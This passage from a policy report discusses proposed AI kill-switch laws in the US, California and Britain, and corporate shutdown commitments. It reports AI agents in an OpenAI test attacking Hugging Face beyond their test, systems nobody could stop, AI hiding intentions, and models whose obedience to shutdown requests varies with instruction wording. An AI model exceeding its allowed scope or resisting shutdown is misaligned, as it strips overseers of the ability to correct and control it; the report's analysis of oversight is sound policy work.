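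Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. Paul argued that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay. Lieu's bill would address much of Paul's objection, since few makers of medical software would meet its thresholds. But shutting down a large model would also stop any medical software that depended on it. The bill would have the Secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and consider requiring companies to be able to move such work to a backup.

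### What the bills would miss

Lieu's bill would exclude incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that an event identical to OpenAI's July incident would therefore not appear to trigger the emergency power. A lawyer could argue that the agents' attack on Hugging Face was no longer part of a test, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could rule either way. Congress could fix this by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

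The second gap is open-weight models. Lieu has said that his bill as written would not affect them and called them a difficult problem, according to another page from his office. SB 1047 had a similar limit, since it would have required developers to shut down only the derivatives they controlled.

Both bills therefore apply mainly to deployments that a developer can already stop. They would still have some value, because the developer would have to make sure its controls worked. Under Lieu's bill, it would also have to confirm that it had carried out an order, and the government would check afterwards. But a better switch wouldn't have helped OpenAI in July, because it didn't know what was happening. Lieu's bill would require companies to report incidents to the government within 15 days of learning of them, which is far too slow for an attack that took three days.

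The bills would also do little about many of the autonomous systems that people have failed to stop. Of Perez's 30 incidents in which nobody had the technical means to stop an agentic system, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. Few of those vehicles and robots would have come near a threshold of $100 million in training costs.

None of this is likely to become law soon. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in mid-September that Congress had no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or two other Senate AI bills. Semafor said the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027 was a different one, from senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, and a bill that does so need not include an off switch.

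### California's order and Britain's refusal

On September 18, 2026, two years after vetoing a mandatory off switch for AI, Newsom signed an executive order that revisited the idea. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the order gave state agencies until November 16 to report on whether requiring a switch for the most advanced models is feasible, but does not itself require one. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) adds that he also wanted recommendations on outside safety evaluators and on making companies report more incidents in which they lose control of an AI. The recommendations could lead to a special session of the legislature. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026)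 names the experts he chose on September 23 to help with the work.

A week before Newsom's order, the British government rejected a call for the state to have the power to order an emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning model. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed the power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". The spokesperson added that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.

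The government's argument about models is true, but it doesn't answer the case for the amendment, because an emergency power would usually act on a deployment of a model. Britain can't turn off a model that runs in other countries, but it could order a British company to stop an agent on a server in Manchester. If that agent were interfering with hospitals, the order could prevent harm even though the same model kept running abroad.

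Its argument is stronger against people who hope a national switch would protect them from much more capable AI. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's view that a switch in a single country would do little. A British order might stop the agent in Manchester, but it couldn't stop an American company's system from causing harm in Britain.

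### What companies promise

AI developers have also written rules for themselves. Perez found that the main safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying a model's development or release, but not stopping a model already in use. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's highest level of hacking risk, so it paused internal uses that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued developing the model.

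President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", recommends several layers of controls and audits. The companies made no further promises about off switches in it, and it contains no equivalent of Trump's "little gear" for halting a rogue AI.

Microsoft has gone further in a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. In a 2022 standard, Microsoft told developers to explain to the people overseeing a system how to interrupt it. The new code governs the model's own behavior, so its requirements are close to corrigibility. Microsoft had not yet used the draft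 in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. It is not yet known how well its models will follow the code, and tests of other companies' models have shown that whether a model obeys a shutdown request can depend on a few words in its instructions.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also wants a control that doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026) reports his argument that a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. A bank that suspects a senior trader can cancel her access, so it doesn't have to rely on her to stop trading when asked. Nadella's rule and the draft code work well together because each helps if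 the other fails.

### Why the law requires a switch for agents

Nadella compares AI models with employees, who are agents, and concludes that someone must be able to stop the models, but he doesn't suggest that this makes them tools. The AI Kill Switch Act takes a similar approach. Its definition of an AI system includes a "tool" that "operates autonomously", and the incidents it lists include hiding an intention and pursuing an unintended goal, neither of which a hammer can do. The bill would require an off switch for these systems because they may choose their own actions, and it would still treat them as able to do so after the switch was installed.

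The bill has to require an off switch and also describe the system as something that could act against the switch, because what the system might hide or which goals it might pursue could stop the switch from working. If a working switch turned an agent into a tool, a company that obeyed the bill would no longer have an agent, and there would be little reason to worry about these risks.

An off switch would preserve people's power over an AI system, which is the part of the switch criterion that held up earlier in this report, but the system would still plan and choose its actions as before. A defender of the criterion could argue that lawmakers require the switch precisely so that AI remains a tool, and many lawmakers might agree. But legislators choose definitions for practical reasons, so a statute can't settle what an agent is. These rules do show that lawmakers can require an off switch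 without first deciding whether AI is a tool.

If companies have a duty to keep an AI's off switch working, they also can't use losing control of the AI as an excuse, as the switch criterion would allow. Under Lieu's bill, a company would have to report a loss of control, and it could be fined up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain the means to shut the system down.

Since 1893, the US Congress has required interstate railroads to fit trains with continuous brakes so that the engineer can control their speed. If those brakes fail on a hill, nobody can stop the train for a while, but the railroad still owns the train and is responsible for its brakes.
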